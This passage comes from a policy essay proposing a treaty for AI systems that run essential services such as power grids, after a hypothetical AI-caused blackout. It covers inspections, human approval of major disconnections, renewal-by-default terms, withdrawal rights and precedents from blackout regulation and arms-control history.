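By this stage public concern would probably have fallen a long way, so the case for further agreement would have to rest more on the investigation's findings. Governments could then agree on inspections and a few limits for AI systems that control essential services. For example, a person would have to approve the disconnection of any major power line, and operators would have to prove every year that they could run the grid without AI.

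The history of North American grids suggests that inspection needs legal force. After a large blackout in 1965, utilities founded a council that wrote voluntary standards. Bills to make such standards mandatory had been before Congress since at least 2000, but Congress did not pass a law until 2005, two years after the next great blackout. The first mandatory standards became enforceable in June 2007. Two years may be enough to adopt inspection but not to get it working everywhere.

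The first limits should be modest, as the ozone treaty's were. Limits on training the most capable AI models would cost companies and governments far more and would probably take more than two years to negotiate. If governments held out for these stricter limits, they might have no agreement at all when attention moved on. Some people would consider starting with modest limits dangerously slow, since a system that could disable four countries' grids might be followed by a worse one.

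Technical details written into an AI treaty would soon become outdated, as the short list of diseases in the old health regulations did. The treaty itself could require operators to keep essential services running if their AI fails, and leave the tests and numbers to an annex with an adjustment clause. Flexible rules can also be weakened, as bank capital rules have been, so loosening the annex could require a larger majority than tightening it.

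Rivals may still sign an agreement and cheat on it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, and Russia's president acknowledged the violation only in 1992. A government would gain much less by hiding unsafe grid software, because its own cities would lose power if the software failed.

Governments would also find it easier to accept inspections of power companies than of AI developers. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. Inspectors would not need to see model weights to test whether a grid works without AI. But they would not discover an AI system that a government had built to attack other countries' grids. Preventing governments from building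 such systems would take a different agreement, with much more intrusive checks.

### Review, expiry or renewal by default

Each part of the response needs a way to correct mistakes. The main options differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Method | If nobody acts | Main danger | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Members hold the review but change nothing | Duty to notify |
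| Automatic expiry | The rule ends | A few opponents block renewal | Emergency powers |
| Renewal by default | The rule continues for another fixed term | A poor rule survives through neglect | Inspections and limits |

The suggested end dates depend on whether it would be worse to let a measure lapse or to keep it too long. A duty to warn neighbours takes little effort to meet, and they would badly miss it if it lapsed, so it should have no end date. The power to shut down an AI system is easy to abuse and matters mainly during an emergency, so it should expire unless legislators vote to keep it.

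It is harder to decide how long inspections and limits should last, because they could become either obsolete or more necessary. Five-year terms that renew unless a majority of members votes to end them would be a reasonable compromise. The secretariat could publish a review a year before each renewal. Because renewal would be automatic, a single opponent could not end the rules by delaying a vote, as one did with the American chemical security programme. Members worried about being bound forever would have a regular date to argue for change.

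The treaty would also need a right to withdraw, because some governments would join only if they could leave without other members' consent. Members could discourage withdrawal by refusing to connect their power grids to those of countries that reject inspection. This would be a serious deterrent in Europe, where countries routinely trade electricity, but a much weaker one for an island country with its own grid.
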